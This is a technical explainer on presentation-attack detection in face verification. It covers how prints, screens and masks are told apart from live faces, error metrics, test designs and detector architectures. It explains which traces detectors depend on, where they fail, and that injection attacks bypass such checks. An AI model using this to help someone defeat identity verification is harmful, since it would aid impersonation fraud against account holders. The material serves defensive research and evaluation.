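# Detecting photos, screens and masks in face verification: why deployed systems find it harder than laboratory benchmarks

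## What liveness checking is and how its errors are counted

Face verification automatically compares a face image with a reference image, such as a passport photo, to check whether both show the same person. Banks use it when customers open accounts from home, and governments use it for online services. No staff watch the camera, so somebody can hold up a photograph of another person, play a video on a screen or wear a mask. Liveness checking, which specialists call presentation-attack detection (PAD), is the part of the system that distinguishes these attacks from genuine attempts. Detectors with very low error rates on research datasets often do much worse on ordinary people's phones, or against kinds of attack that their developers had no examples of.

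### From selfie to decision

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote identity check, such as one for opening a bank account from home, into three subsystems. One validates the identity document, one matches the selfie to the portrait on the document, and one performs presentation attack detection (PAD).

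The applicant photographs the document and then takes a selfie. Many apps use auto-capture, in which the software looks for a face in the camera's view, waits until it is near the centre and a suitable size, and then takes the picture. Software may also crop the picture around the face before passing it on. The capture app in Howard and colleagues' test used Apple's face-detection software on iPhones and Google's on Android phones. Because the two programs cropped faces differently, the framing of the pictures sent to the PAD software depended on the phone.

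The PAD software then scores how much the image looks like an attack, and the matcher scores how similar the face is to the portrait. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, describe two ways of joining these steps. In a serial arrangement, PAD runs first and only images that pass it go to the matcher. In a parallel arrangement, both run at once and the system merges their scores. This is faster, but it also uses computing resources to match attacks. In either arrangement, the applicant gets through, has to try again, or waits while a human examiner reviews the case.

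Improving the matcher does not make the PAD step unnecessary. Developers build matchers to tell people apart, and a good one gives a high similarity score to two pictures of the same person despite differences in lighting, pose and camera. It should therefore also give a high score to a good printed photograph of the account holder. PAD cannot replace the matcher either, because a live stranger passes the PAD step and fails at the matcher. Identity-proofing guidelines from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accordingly list biometric comparison and PAD as separate controls against identity theft, with PAD used to confirm that the applicant is genuinely present.

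### What counts as an attack

The common vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The object or body feature an attacker uses is called the attack instrument, and an artificial one is called an artefact. Presentation attack detection (PAD) means automatically distinguishing attacks from genuine ("bona fide") presentations.

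Whether something counts as an attack depends on the person's goal, yet ISO/IEC adds that PAD cannot infer intent. Software can only classify what the camera recorded. For example, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's evaluation of commercial and academic detectors, treats surgical and fabric masks as one category of attack, although a patient who wears one to a clinic may produce exactly the same image without meaning to deceive anyone.

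ISO/IEC also defines "liveness detection" more narrowly than PAD, as measuring anatomical features or reactions, such as a pulse or the iris's response to light, to determine whether a living person is present at the point of capture. A detector that finds the edge of a sheet of paper is doing PAD but not liveness detection in this sense. Signs of life also don't rule out an attack, since a person wearing a silicone mask is alive and can blink. In commercial use, the two terms usually refer to the same component.

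Attackers attempt either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be recognised as somebody else, for example to get into that person's bank account. In evasion, the attacker tries not to be recognised, perhaps to slip past a watchlist or enrol a second time under a new name. An impostor who targets a particular person needs an artefact that passes the PAD step as natural, passes the image-quality checks and matches that person's reference. Someone evading recognition does not need a match and hopes to avoid one. The main threat to remote account opening is impersonation, but duplicate enrolment also matters.

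Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues sort the common attacks by instrument into photographs, videos and masks. A photograph may be printed on paper or shown on a screen. A video on a screen adds blinking and other movement, and a mask adds the three-dimensional shape of a face. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues use "replay" only for video, whereas Ngan and colleagues put printed photos and still photos on a tablet in one "print/replay" category. For a system that receives one still image, the difference between a photo and a video on a screen largely disappears, because a single frame of either is a picture of a display.

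### Passive, active, software, hardware

A passive check analyses images or video that the system has already captured. An active check requires the user to do something during capture, such as blink or turn their head, so an attacker must produce the right response at the right moment. Active checks can stop many attacks that use a static picture, but they take time and require the user's cooperation.

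PAD methods also differ in the equipment they use. Software-based PAD works only on the ordinary image or video. Hardware-based PAD also uses dedicated components such as near-infrared or thermal cameras, depth sensors, or lights that flash in a controlled way. A depth sensor can directly measure that a print is flat, while software has to infer this from the pixels. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues report that hardware approaches tend to detect attacks well but remain uncommon because the components are expensive and most devices lack them.

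All of these checks assume that the image came from the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false image or video into the software in place of the camera's output, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that the phone or computer treats as a real one. A face-swapped video played on a tablet in front of the lens is a presentation attack, and the tablet's screen may leave traces in the image. If the same video is fed in digitally, it is an injection attack and there is no screen to detect. ISO/IEC's PAD standards cover only attacks at the capture device, and Ngan and colleagues left injection out of their evaluation, so a good PAD result is not evidence that a system resists injection. Regulators have begun to treat injection separately, and the fourth revision of NIST's identity guidelines adds requirements for detecting it, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara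 updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Some products must work passively, in software, on a single picture. Ngan and colleagues give two examples. A shop may take a passport photo with a generic portrait camera, and the passport agency can then examine only the file it receives. At some countries' border control points, the camera has no PAD module, and a remote server checks the image instead. A bank's server has the same limits if the app sends it a single selfie. It cannot prompt the user to blink, measure depth or compare frames, and if the app has cropped the picture, it cannot examine the face's surroundings either. However, this approach is convenient because it needs no special device or extra action from the user, and an organisation can run a newer detector on images it collected earlier.

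### Two errors and one threshold

Presentation attack detection (PAD) software can make two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attack presentations wrongly accepted as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations wrongly flagged as attacks. A high APCER makes the system less secure, and a high BPCER causes trouble for honest users.

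Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold T at which an image starts to count as an attack. Suppose that a higher score means "more like an attack", as in NIST's evaluation. With N genuine presentations scoring b₁ to b_N, and P attack presentations scoring p₁ to p_P, Ngan and colleagues compute

BPCER(T) = (1/N) × Σ H(bᵢ − T)

APCER(T) = 1 − (1/P) × Σ H(pᵢ − T)

where H equals 1 if the quantity in brackets is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Each sum simply counts the scores at or above the threshold. BPCER is the fraction of genuine scores that reach it, and APCER is the fraction of attack scores that do not.

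An invented example shows how the two are related. Ten genuine users receive the scores 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75. Ten attacks receive 0.35, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99.

| Threshold | Genuine users flagged | BPCER | Attacks accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
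| 0.8 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

With a threshold of 0.3, the system stops every attack but turns away three genuine users. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets in every genuine user, but also half the attacks. No threshold eliminates both errors because the scores overlap. One genuine user has a higher suspicion score (0.75) than four of the attacks. Only a detector that separates the two groups better can lower both errors at once.

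A change in conditions can also raise the error rate when the threshold stays the same. If the same ten users sat in a darker room and each of their scores rose by 0.25, four of them instead of two would reach the 0.5 threshold, and BPCER would double. Products usually come with the threshold already set. Before Howard and colleagues ran their test, for instance, the vendors had configured their systems to aim for a BPCER of 1%.

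A system can lower either error rate by letting the other rise, so one rate means little without the other. Ngan and colleagues fix one at 1% and report the other. They suggest limiting BPCER where large numbers of presumably honest people pass through, as at automated border gates, and limiting APCER where fraud is costly, as with access to bank accounts. The requirements in ISO/IEC (2024), the Czech edition of the testing standard, rule out averaging the two rates into one figure.

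Testers have to compute APCER separately for each species of attack instrument, meaning a class of instruments that share a production method. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) shows why with two imaginary systems tested against ten species. The first detects every presentation from nine species and none from the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. For security decisions, ISO/IEC therefore recommends using the APCER of the most successful species within the level of skill and resources under test. It also warns that error rates for one set of instruments cannot be assumed to hold for another set, or even to be reproducible in another laboratory.

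An attack that gets past PAD still has to match the reference image, so APCER is not the rate at which fraud succeeds, although Ngan and colleagues describe it that way. ISO/IEC has a separate measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, for impostor attacks that the complete system accepts.

BPCER depends on whom the testers count as a genuine user. ISO/IEC's definition covers all good-faith presentations, including those by people with little skill or training. False alarms may be most frequent among people who only just follow the instructions, so leaving them out of a test can make the system look easier to use than it is. Testers must also decide how to count failures to respond. Ngan and colleagues treat an image that the software cannot process as a detected attack, so a failure on a genuine image raises BPCER and a failure on an attack image counts as a success. Howard and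 colleagues also count non-responses to genuine users as errors, which seems right from the user's side, since a person who gets no response is no better off than one who is rejected.

### Technology, scenario and operational tests

The same detector can have quite different error rates depending on where the test images come from. Howard and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test.

A technology test runs every algorithm on the same fixed collection of stored images, which makes it cheap and repeatable. NIST's evaluation is a technology test that uses about 21,000 genuine and 20,000 attack presentations, mostly still images, which NIST withheld from developers. Such a test includes no live capture and no real users, so it cannot detect problems such as a user holding the phone awkwardly or an app taking the picture too soon. If the dataset is public, developers may also have trained on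 the test images.

In a scenario test, volunteers use the technology in a simulation of its intended setting. Howard and colleagues recruited 634 paid volunteers in September 2024, collected selfies on three smartphone models under different capture conditions, and ran nine commercial PAD systems on the images. The testers knew that every volunteer was genuine, and they could deliberately vary the lighting or the capture procedure, so they could attribute a change in BPCER to a cause. Scenario tests cost more, however, and are harder to repeat exactly.

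An operational test measures the live system with its actual users, so its conditions are the most realistic, but the evaluator has much less control. In particular, the evaluator doesn't know which customers are fraudulent when they arrive, and an attack that the system accepts looks like any other successful check. Live traffic therefore gives a trustworthy APCER only if the evaluator stages known attacks or learns of the fraud in some other way.

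## What a single image can reveal about a photo, a screen or a mask

In a genuine selfie, the camera photographs the face directly. With a printed or displayed face, someone has already photographed the person, a printer or screen has reproduced that photograph, and the verification camera photographs the reproduction. *Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing* (Cai, Soh and colleagues, 2024) calls making and photographing the copy "recapturing", and notes that an image may go through it more than once. Each extra step can change the image, and a detector with only one frame must look for those changes.

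### How a copy differs from the face

*Face De-Spoofing* (Jourabloo, Liu and Liu, 2018) gives four causes for the way a print or screen changes the image of a face. The print or screen has a narrower range of colours than the original. It builds the picture from dots or pixels, often at a different size, and so loses fine detail. Its surface reflects light from the surroundings, and its regular grid can interfere with the grid of the camera's sensor.

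They summarise all this in one equation. Let x̂ be the picture of the live face, written as a long list of pixel values, and let x be the picture of the copy. Then

x = Ax̂ + n = x̂ + N(x̂), where N(x̂) = (A − I)x̂ + n

The matrix A stands for changes that depend on the face image itself, such as compressed colours and lost detail, and n stands for what the copy adds, such as reflections. I is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. N(x̂) is therefore the total difference between the copy and the live picture, and it is zero for a live face.

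To see how copying changes a picture, Jourabloo and colleagues took one high-quality live picture, made a print and a screen copy of it, aligned the copies with the original and subtracted the original from each. They then used a Fourier transform, which measures how strong the patterns at each scale are. Both copies differed from the original at coarse scales, mainly because their colours had shifted. The print also produced a few sharp peaks at fine scales, which indicate a small pattern repeating across the image. The screen produced peaks from its pixel grid, along with coarser bands. In both cases the differences covered the whole picture. The demonstration used one face and very careful alignment, so it shows that such traces can occur but not how often. A deployed detector has a harder task because it has no original to subtract.

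### Dots, colours and lost detail

A printer has only a few inks, so it imitates smooth shades with tiny dots of varying size or spacing, a technique called halftoning. In one of Cai and colleagues' simulations, a 3 × 3 cluster of dots replaces each patch of grey, and filling zero to nine of the dots gives ten shades. At a normal viewing distance, the eye blends the dots together, as does a camera with too little resolution to separate them. A camera that resolves the dots records a texture that skin does not have.

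Colour changes because screens mix red, green and blue light, while printers mix cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink. Each method can produce only some of the colours in a real scene, and this set is called its gamut. When a device replaces a colour outside its gamut with one inside it, two slightly different skin tones may become the same. The range of brightness also shrinks. No part of a print can be brighter than the bare paper, and even the darkest ink reflects some light.

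Boulkenafet, Komulainen and Hadid (2015), in *Face Anti-Spoofing Based on Color Texture Analysis*, argue that detectors should examine colour separately from brightness. They expected higher-quality copies to be hard or nearly impossible to detect from the brightness of webcam-quality images alone. The colour channels still contain the effects of the copy's limited colour range and small local irregularities from the reproduction process.

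Unusual colour is weak evidence of an attack by itself, because different cameras also render the same face in different colours. Cai and colleagues imitated this variation by converting training images between 11 colour profiles, and did not label the results as attacks.

Blur is also ambiguous. A copy cannot contain more detail than the original photograph. Resizing for the printer or screen may remove some detail, and the second lens adds its own blur, so pores, fine hairs and the edges of the eyelashes may look softer. A genuine selfie can lose the same detail through a shaking hand, a cheap camera or the phone's own image processing. Cai and colleagues therefore treat motion blur and low resolution as possible in any picture, but label images with added print dots, screen reflections or moiré as attacks. A detector from Michigan State University (MSU) combines blurriness with a measure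 of mirror-like reflection and two measures of colour.

### Moiré: when two grids meet

Moiré is a pattern of broad bands or ripples that appears when two fine, regular patterns overlap and differ slightly in spacing or angle. A screen is a grid of pixels and a camera sensor is a grid of light detectors, so photographing a screen can produce moiré. The sensor takes too few samples to record the screen's fine pattern correctly, so the photo shows bands that exist on neither grid.

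Suppose the screen's pattern has 90 lines, each a full cycle from light to dark and back, across a width that the sensor samples 100 times. Between samples, the pattern advances 0.9 of a cycle, which looks the same in the recorded brightness as moving back 0.1 of a cycle. After ten samples, these backward steps add up to one full cycle, so the 100 samples show 10 broad lines instead of 90 fine ones.

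The same result follows from the formula for a wave. Sample number n lies at position n/100, so its brightness varies as

cos(2π × 90 × n/100) = cos(2πn − 2π × 10 × n/100) = cos(2π × 10 × n/100)

The last step holds because n is a whole number, a cosine repeats every 2π, and an angle and its negative have the same cosine. Nobody can determine from these samples whether the original had 90 lines or 10. A sensor needs more than two samples per cycle to record a pattern correctly, so this one can only handle patterns with fewer than 50 lines per unit. Finer patterns show up as false, coarser ones, an effect called aliasing.

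A small change in the screen's distance or angle can greatly change the bands. If a slightly different distance fits 95 lines into the same width, the sensor records 5 bands instead of 10. Tilting the screen makes the line spacing vary across the picture, which can bend the bands.

Real moiré is also often coloured. Each screen pixel is made of smaller coloured elements, and most camera sensors sit behind a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so the bands for different colours do not line up. Cai and colleagues imitated this variety by applying ten random changes of perspective to each of 19 arrangements of coloured screen elements, which gave 190 moiré textures.

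Researchers disagree on whether moiré always appears when a camera photographs a screen. The arithmetic above suggests that it does not, because the result depends on how the two grids line up. *Face-Spoofing 2D-Detection Based on Moiré-Pattern Analysis* (Garcia and de Queiroz) sets out particular conditions under which moiré arises, and *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) describes visible ripples when a camera views a display from certain positions. *Learning Multiple Explainable and Generalizable Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls moiré inevitable, which seems too strong.

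Moiré does not prove that there is a screen, either. *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (Wei and Guo, 2026) studies the moiré that cameras record from finely woven clothing, so a genuine user in a striped shirt could produce it. Screen moiré tends to spread over the whole image regardless of what the screen shows, while fabric moiré usually stays on the cloth and follows its folds. When software trained to remove screen moiré was tested on pictures of fabric, it left some of the ripples and erased some of the real weave. The paper is about photo restoration, but it suggests that a detector should consider where the bands are as well as whether any exist, because bands that cross both the face and the background are much more suspicious than ripples on a collar.

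### Reflections, edges and hands

Glossy screens and some prints act partly as mirrors. The camera may then record a window, a lamp or the person holding the phone on top of the displayed face. Cai and colleagues model this as a blend:

recorded image = (1 − γ) × face image + γ × reflected scene

In their simulations, γ ranges from 0.03 to 0.2, so the reflected scene contributes between 3% and 20% of each pixel's value. They chose this range to generate training images, so it is not a measurement of how strong reflections are in real attacks.

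Paper can also leave a subtler trace in specular reflection, the light that bounces directly off a surface. A rough surface breaks up this reflection. In *Is physics-based liveness detection truly possible with a single image?*, Bai, Ng and colleagues found the fine texture of printed paper in this light and used it to detect prints from one picture. Skin, especially on an oily forehead, and glasses also reflect specularly, so the useful evidence is the shape and position of the reflection. A highlight that runs straight across the nose and cheek fits a flat sheet better than a curved face.

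The most obvious sign of an attack may lie outside the face. A wide picture can include the frame of a phone, the edge of a sheet of paper or the fingers holding it. Bian and colleagues name the copy's edge, moiré, reflections and the copy's flatness as the four main cues people use to recognise an attack. They enlarged the crop around each face in their experiments so that these edges would be visible. This evidence is missing when the copy fills the picture or the app has cropped tightly.

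### Masks

The recapture model fits masks poorly. The camera photographs a mask directly, as it would a face, so the picture need not contain printed dots or a screen grid. A mask also has a three-dimensional nose, cheeks and chin, and Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note that depth information loses its value against masks.

*From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) describes a language model that can run image-analysis tools before deciding whether a face is genuine. In one example, a frequency test found clear repeating patterns in a picture of a screen but no strong evidence in a picture from a mask dataset. The model still classified the second picture as an attack, based on the mask's unnatural shape and a separate test of local texture.

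Much of the remaining evidence comes from the mask's surface. Real skin reflects some light directly, while the rest enters the skin, scatters and comes out with a colour that depends on blood and pigment. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues list absorption, reflection, scattering and refraction as properties that can separate skin from an imitation. An artificial surface may be too shiny, too even in colour or too smooth. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) reports that common masks still have flaws in colour and texture, but that detecting the most realistic ones requires better methods of extracting texture from the image.

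A mask must usually have openings around the eyes and mouth, which can reveal it in a photo. There may be a visible step where the mask does not lie flat, or a sudden change of colour where the wearer's own skin shows. Sanders and Jenkins (2018), in *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection*, measured how useful such clues are to people. They showed 30 volunteers single photographs, half of real faces and half of masks, and asked which people were wearing masks. When half of the masks were cheap party masks, the volunteers recognised 98% of these but only 40% of the realistic masks. A second group, who saw no party masks, recognised 74% of the realistic masks and correctly accepted 91% of the real faces.

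Sanders and Jenkins then averaged all the mask pictures and all the face pictures and subtracted one average from the other. The averages differed most around the eyes. Sanders and Jenkins divided the faces into 30 horizontal strips and compared this map of differences with the judgements of the best and worst performers. In the strip just below the eyes, the correlation was 0.95 for the best six volunteers and 0.59 for the worst six. They suggest that this strip is informative because real lower eyelashes create strong local contrast that the masks lacked, and because real skin changes colour gradually there. The mouth did not stand out in the same way in this analysis.

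People make mistakes even when they can compare a realistic mask directly with a real face. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019), in *More human than human*, showed people one of each side by side and asked them to pick the mask. They were wrong 33% of the time when they saw the pair for half a second and 20% of the time when they had no time limit, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The errors were spread across the whole set of realistic masks, so a few exceptionally good ones did not cause the result.

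These studies used photographs from the internet, often from mask makers and enthusiasts, so the percentages may not apply to selfies. Software can also measure differences that people overlook. Still, the studies indicate that the evidence in one picture of a good mask is slight and confined to small areas. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, people viewed a mask wearer in person from two metres away, and those who recognised the mask gave many different reasons, so no single feature seems to have revealed it.

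### What one frame leaves out

A still image contains no movement, so software can't look for blinking or changes of expression, or compare how the face and the background move, as it can in a video. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues explain that a real head usually moves independently of the room behind it. A face and background shown on the same screen tend to move together when the screen moves.

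Movement also reveals depth through parallax. When a camera moves sideways, objects shift in the picture in inverse proportion to their distance, so near objects shift more than distant ones. If the tip of the nose is 40 cm away and the ears are 50 cm away, the nose shifts 25% more. On a flat print facing the camera, the nose and ears are at the same distance and shift equally. A single frame offers only indirect clues to depth, such as shading and perspective, and these can mislead. A photograph of a face already contains the shading of a real, three-dimensional face, and a picture of that photograph reproduces it.

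Video can also reveal a pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, causing a colour change too small for people to notice. Remote photoplethysmography uses software to track this change and look for a regular rhythm. A heart that beats 72 times a minute produces 1.2 cycles a second, so by the same sampling rule as in the moiré example, the camera must record more than 2.4 frames a second to measure the rhythm. It must also record several beats to separate the rhythm from noise. A single frame shows the skin's colour at only one moment, so it cannot reveal a pulse. Pulse detection is particularly useful against masks because it does not depend on how realistic they look. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues caution that some videos and well-executed mask attacks can still deceive methods based on changes over time.

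Dedicated sensors, such as depth and thermal cameras, record information that an ordinary colour picture lacks. *Specular- and Diffuse-reflection-based Face Spoofing Detection for Mobile Devices* (2019) points out that displays emit only visible light, so an infrared picture of a screen does not show the face on it. *UiAs* (2026) tests how a surface responds to wireless signals. It argues that masks come in too many materials for a detector to model each one, whereas real skin responds in a characteristic way.

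### Why no trace is always present

The traces differ by type of attack. Print dots come from printers and pixel grids from screens, while a mask may produce neither. Framing determines whether an edge is visible, and geometry affects moiré. Cai and colleagues conclude from this that a trace can suggest an attack, but its absence does not indicate a real face. A detector that relied on moiré, for example, would accept a printed photograph that had none.

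Bian and colleagues tested how much different traces contribute. They trained a neural network to recognise edges, moiré, reflections and facial depth, then retrained it with one of the first three left out. Each time, they trained on one public dataset and tested on another. They measured the half total error rate, the average of APCER and BPCER.

| Traces used in training | Error on Replay-Attack | Error on CASIA-MFSD |
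|---|---|---|
| All four | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| Without reflections | 25.7% | 35.2% |
| Without moiré | 29.0% | 34.1% |
| Without edges | 23.7% | 37.2% |

Leaving out any trace increased the error, but the most useful trace depended on the test data. The error rose most without moiré on Replay-Attack and without edges on CASIA-MFSD. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because it rests on only two datasets and one figure for each condition. The results support using several traces together, although the error was still large with all of them.

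Better reproduction makes a copy harder to detect from a single image. In the equation from Jourabloo and colleagues, a more faithful copy has a matrix A closer to the identity and a smaller added term n, so the total difference N shrinks. *A simple and effective image-statistics-based approach to detecting recaptured images* describes high-quality pictures of LCD screens as extremely easy to obtain, so this is a practical concern. If a copy and a live face produced identical pixels, no detector could distinguish them from that image, however much data it had learned from. Detection fails even before the difference reaches zero, once it is smaller than the ordinary variation between cameras, rooms and faces, which the detector must learn to ignore.

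## How a detector turns an image into a decision

A single-image detector finds the face, cuts out a region around it and resizes that region to a fixed number of pixels. It then turns the pixels into measurements called features, combines the features into a score and compares the score with the threshold. Detectors from the past fifteen years differ mainly in how they obtain the features. Early researchers designed the features by hand, and later ones trained neural networks to find them.

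### Finding, cropping and resizing the face

A face detector first draws a box around the face. Many systems also locate landmarks such as the eyes and use them to adjust the box or straighten a tilted face. *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (George and Marcel, 2019), for example, rotates each picture until the eyes are level and then resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels.

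The developer must also decide how much background to keep, because the edge of a print or screen lies outside the face. Yang, Lei and Li (2014), in *Learn Convolutional Neural Network for Face Anti-Spoofing*, tried a tight box around the face and four larger ones, up to 2.6 times its size. On the public CASIA-MFSD dataset, the half total error rate from single frames was 7.4% with the tight box, 5.1% with a box 1.8 times as large and 7.0% with the largest. On Replay-Attack, the tight box had the lowest error at the chosen threshold, but the largest box performed best across all thresholds.

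Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two datasets show attacks. In CASIA-MFSD, a real room is visible around the copy, so a very large box adds scenery that looks the same in genuine and attack images. In Replay-Attack, the copy fills the picture, so all the extra background also contains evidence of copying. The best crop therefore depends on how the attacker frames the copy, which developers cannot know in advance.

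A larger crop also leaves fewer pixels for the face. Yang and colleagues resized every crop to 128 × 128 pixels, so the face was only about 49 pixels wide in the largest one. Some detectors use more than one crop to avoid this trade-off. According to *spoof detection models*, in the documentation of the face-recognition app FaceNet Android, the openly published Silent-Face-Anti-Spoofing detector takes crops 2.7 and 4 times the size of the face, shrinks both to 80 × 80 pixels and combines the two predictions. In the wider crop, which may show the edge of a screen, the face is only about 20 pixels wide, too small to hold much skin texture.

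Resizing can also erase the evidence. If the software shrinks a face from 896 pixels wide to 224, a print pattern that repeated every 6 pixels now repeats every 1.5. The smaller image cannot show a pattern that fine, so it either loses the pattern or shows a false, coarser one, as with moiré. A better camera therefore helps only if the detector keeps the extra detail. Verifik's *Face Image Requirements*, a vendor's guide for customers, says a larger image does not improve the result once the face box exceeds the minimum of 224 × 224 pixels.

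### Texture measures designed by hand

Early software detectors computed their features with fixed formulas. Researchers wanted to capture the difference in texture between skin and paper or a screen without adding hardware or asking the user to do anything. One popular formula, the local binary pattern (LBP), records whether each pixel's neighbours are lighter or darker than the pixel itself. Take this invented 3 × 3 patch of brightness values:

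| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 131 | 128 | 126 |
| 117 | **120** | 124 |
| 109 | 112 | 115 |

The central pixel has a brightness of 120. Each neighbour counts as 1 if it is at least that bright and as 0 otherwise. Clockwise from the top left, the neighbours are 131, 128, 126, 124, 115, 112, 109 and 117, which gives 11110000. Read as a binary number, this gives the central pixel a code of 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 = 240. The code describes an edge with a lighter area above and a darker one below. If a lamp made all nine pixels brighter by 20, the code would stay the same, which makes LBP less sensitive to the overall light level.

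Eight neighbours allow 256 codes, but many detectors give separate categories only to the "uniform" ones, which change between 0 and 1 at most twice around the circle. There are 58 uniform codes: all zeros, all ones, and a single run of one to seven ones starting at any of the eight positions (7 × 8 = 56). All the other codes share one category, making 59 categories in total. For example, 11110000 is uniform, but if noise lowered the 128 in the patch to 118, the code would become 10110000, which changes four times and falls into the shared category.

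Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2012), in *On the Effectiveness of Local Binary Patterns in Face Anti-spoofing*, built a simple detector from these codes. They resized each face to 64 × 64 pixels, computed a code for each pixel and counted how often each of the 59 categories occurred, which reduced about 4,000 codes to 59 numbers. They tested three ways of classifying these lists of numbers on Replay-Attack, a dataset they created with videos of 50 people and attacks using prints, phones and tablets.

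The simplest method compared each list with the average for genuine faces, and its half total error rate was 34.0%. A weighted sum of the 59 numbers, with weights learned from both genuine and attack images, reduced this to 17.2%. A support vector machine (SVM), which can learn a curved boundary between the two groups, reached 15.2%. However, it was slow because it used 25,717 stored training examples to classify each new face.

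Small software details also affected the error rate. Chingovska and colleagues rebuilt an earlier LBP detector whose developers had reported an error of 2.5% on a dataset of printed photos, but the rebuilt version had an error of 13.2%. They found that the original software sometimes miscalculated the brightness between pixels, which changed about 4% of the codes in some test images. They could not explain why the incorrect codes gave better results.

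According to Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues, the main drawback of texture methods is that they need high-resolution images, and they also work poorly in bad light. A fixed formula also measures only what its designer chose to include. Basic LBP uses only brightness, and a count of its codes does not record where in the face each one occurred. Researchers could add colour or divide the face into blocks, but each time they had to guess which measurements would be useful.

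### Networks trained on two labels

Neural networks were meant to remove this guesswork. Yang and colleagues describe theirs as the first attempt to use a convolutional neural network for this task. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the image, and each filter responds strongly where the pixels match its pattern. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The network learns all the filters from examples. Yang and colleagues used five layers of filters and three further layers, then passed the features to an SVM. Their best single-frame error on CASIA-MFSD was 5.1%, compared with 23.2% for an earlier LBP detector under the same test rules.

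Later detectors usually let the network produce the score itself. The developer labels each training image y = 1 if it is genuine and y = 0 if it is an attack, and the network outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is genuine. A high score now means "more likely genuine", the reverse of the scale in NIST's evaluation. Training tries to minimise the binary cross-entropy loss:

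L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for any image, and the loss is largest when the network is confident and wrong. For a genuine image the loss is −log p, which with natural logarithms is 0.11 if the network outputs p = 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs p = 0.1. For an attack the loss is −log(1 − p), so the two values swap.

The loss also determines how training corrects the network. The last step usually turns an unrestricted number z into p with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

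dL/dz = p − y

An attack scored 0.9 therefore pushes z down nine times as strongly as one scored 0.1. The software passes this correction back through the layers, changes every filter slightly and repeats this over many images.

The weakness of this method is that the label doesn't indicate why an image is an attack. Liu, Jourabloo and Liu (2018) warn in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* that a network may learn any feature that happens to separate the two groups, such as the frame around a screen. If every screen attack in the training data shows a frame, a network that looks only for frames can reach a low loss but will miss a screen whose frame is outside the picture. A developer also can't tell from a single output which evidence the network used.

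Small datasets make this worse, because a large network can fit details specific to a few dozen people and rooms. George and Marcel therefore started with layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and trained them further on faces. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe a similar approach that starts with networks trained for face recognition.

### Depth maps

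Liu and colleagues gave the network a more detailed target than a single label. They trained it to predict a depth map, a small image in which each value represents how close that part of the face is to the camera. To make the target for a live face, they fitted a three-dimensional face model to the picture and scaled the depths so that the nearest point was 1 and the farthest was 0. For every print or screen, they set the whole 32 × 32 map to 0. They scored each picture by the overall size of the values in its predicted map, which should be large for a live face and close to zero for an attack.

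A copy reproduces the shading of the face, so the network must use other differences, such as texture, to predict a flat depth map for it. Liu and colleagues call the target "pseudo-depth" because the network does not measure depth. Predicting a map helps because the network must give the right answer for each part of the face, which makes it harder to rely on one clue at the edge of the picture.

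To compare the two kinds of training, they used videos of 20 people from their own dataset and tested on another, OULU-NPU. The table shows the share of correct detections at three false detection rates.

| False detection rate | Trained on two labels | Trained on depth maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% | 40.2% |
| 10% | 71.4% | 78.5% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 93.5% |

Depth maps helped most at the strictest setting, though even there the network missed more than half of the cases. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the network trained on two labels also had extra layers. Liu and colleagues' complete system did slightly better, at 45.8% on the strictest setting, but it also estimated a pulse from several video frames, which is not possible with a single selfie.

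A flat depth map is a suitable training target for prints and screens but not for three-dimensional masks. Producing depth maps also takes work, because the developer must fit a face model to every live training image.

### Pixel-wise labels

George and Marcel argued that a detector does not need accurate depth. In their method, Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision (DeepPixBiS), the network divides its output into a 14 × 14 grid. During training, the target for all 196 cells is 1 if the image is genuine and 0 if it is an attack. The software computes the cross-entropy loss for each cell and takes the average. It also computes the ordinary loss for a single overall output, and gives the two equal weight:

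L = 0.5 × L(grid) + 0.5 × L(overall)

After training, the detector discards its overall output and uses the average of the 196 cells as the score. As with depth maps, the network has to find evidence of an attack across the whole face, but the developer needs only the original two labels.

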